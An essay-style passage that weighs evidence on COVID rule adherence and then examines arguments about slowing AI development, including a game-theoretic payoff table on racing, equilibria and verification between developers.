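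Data from the first lockdown fit this explanation. The most deprived people were three times less likely to self-isolate than the most affluent, but said they were just as motivated. New York City offered money, hotel rooms, food and even pet care, and adherence there was as high as 95 per cent. That figure is based partly on a private communication from one of the mayor's advisers, and New York may have measured adherence differently from Britain, so the gap of 77 percentage points between the two is not a reliable estimate of what support can achieve.

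Reicher and Drury summed up their case by saying that failure to follow the rules was "a matter of practicality, not psychology". This goes further than their evidence. Someone may be willing to wear a mask but unwilling to give up £800, even if she could afford it, so high adherence to easy rules is weak evidence of how much people would sacrifice. Surveys about paying for climate action suggest that people also overstate their own motivation.

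Some evidence suggests that willingness to follow pandemic rules did decline. *Public perceptions of non-adherence to COVID-19 measures* (2021) describes an international study in which adherence fell over time for demanding behaviour such as distancing, but not for easier behaviour such as wearing masks. Fatigue might explain this, but so might dwindling savings, which would make the same rule harder to follow in December than in March. The decline later reversed in high- and middle-income countries, which is hard to explain if people had simply run out of willpower.

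Attention to the COVID rules fell during the pandemic. In a survey of more than 2,500 adults by the charity Sense about Science, the share who said they were "very aware" of the rules dropped from 50 per cent in the first six months of the pandemic to 29 per cent by December 2021 (UnHerd, 2021). However, people can stop following the news about a rule and still obey it, and the survey came almost a year after Reicher and Drury's article.

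A government that expects people to tire of restrictions can delay them, as Britain did, or make them easier to follow. Making them easier to follow makes sense even if motivation is falling, because a tired person is more likely to stay at home if somebody pays her wages.

### Can anyone slow the race to build AI?

Some researchers fear advanced AI could escape human control and kill everyone. When somebody proposes that companies and governments slow its development, others often reply that this is impossible. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) collected the reasons she had heard for not trying and disputed many of them. She had no firm view on whether any particular attempt to slow AI was a good idea, but thought people had dismissed the whole category too quickly.

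One reason resembles an argument from human nature. On this view, humanity will build whatever it can, and persuading AI professors of the danger is hopeless, let alone the public. Grace answered with examples of technologies that people have held back over concerns about safety or ethics. American regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection killed 500,000 people a year worldwide. Biologists halted some early experiments on recombinant DNA and then agreed on guidelines for the rest. Hardly anyone pursues genetically modifying humans, even though it might make countries more competitive and they never explicitly coordinated to avoid it.

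These cases refute the claim that people always build what they can. They are weaker evidence about AI, because no government feared that a rival's vaccine or cloned children would overpower it. Nuclear weapons are a closer comparison. Grace counts non-proliferation as an impressive success, and most countries have no nuclear weapons, but several built them. A similar record with AI would not be good enough if a single dangerous system could destroy everyone.

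The argument from incentives does not depend on humans being reckless. Grace credits one version to the blogger Scott Alexander, who warned that campaigners would mostly slow down the United States and the more careful companies, so more reckless developers would build the technology first. Hardin made the same objection to appeals to conscience, which restrain only people who have a conscience. This is a strong objection to asking for voluntary restraint, but it would not apply to a rule that bound every developer.

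Grace also complained that people treat any delay as worthless unless it is permanent. A rule may still be worth having if it stops some dangerous projects or gives researchers a few more years to work on safety.

### Is the race a prisoner's dilemma?

Grace thought that cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma, which is how many people picture an agreement on AI, was only one possibility. Almost nobody eats sand, even without a treaty against it, because people know it would do them no good. If building a certain kind of AI would probably destroy its builder, a developer who understood this would have no more reason to build it than to eat sand.

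The right picture depends on how dangerous racing is. Suppose two developers each choose whether to race or hold back. Each gets 6 if both hold back and 4 if both race. If only one races, it gets 10 and the other gets 0. If either races, there is also some chance of a disaster in which each loses 20.

| What happens | You get, if the chance of disaster is 10% | You get, if the chance of disaster is 30% |
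|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 6 | 6 |
| Only you race | 8 | 4 |
| Both race | 2 | −2 |
| Only the other races | −2 | −6 |

At a 10 per cent chance of disaster, this is a prisoner's dilemma, and each developer does better by racing whatever the other does. At 30 per cent, each does best by matching the other's choice. Both holding back and both racing are then equilibria, so an agreement to hold back could last without punishment if each side trusted the other to keep it. Grace's sand example would need a further assumption, that a second racer makes disaster much more likely. If a second racer raised the chance from 30 to 55 per cent, holding back would be the better choice even against a rival who was racing.

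Two developers with the same motives can therefore disagree about whether to race because they judge the danger differently. A company's decision to race is weak evidence of greed, since the company may think the danger is small or expect its rivals to race anyway.

Verification is a separate difficulty. In the 30 per cent column, a developer that cannot see what its rival is doing will do better by breaking its promise to hold back if it puts the chance that the rival is secretly racing above one in three. The agreement can therefore collapse even if neither side is greedy or reckless. Inspectors could save it without changing anyone's payoffs, provided they could find a hidden project. In the 10 per cent column, inspection alone would achieve nothing, because both sides would want to race even if each could see the other holding back. The agreement would also need penalties, which brings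 back the problem of enforcing a treaty between sovereign states.

By late 2026, the American and Chinese governments were talking about AI but had not announced an agreement to slow its development. Talks can still make each side less afraid that the other is racing, which helps if both think the danger is high. In Ostrom's experiments, talking alone worked best when players had little to gain by breaking their word.
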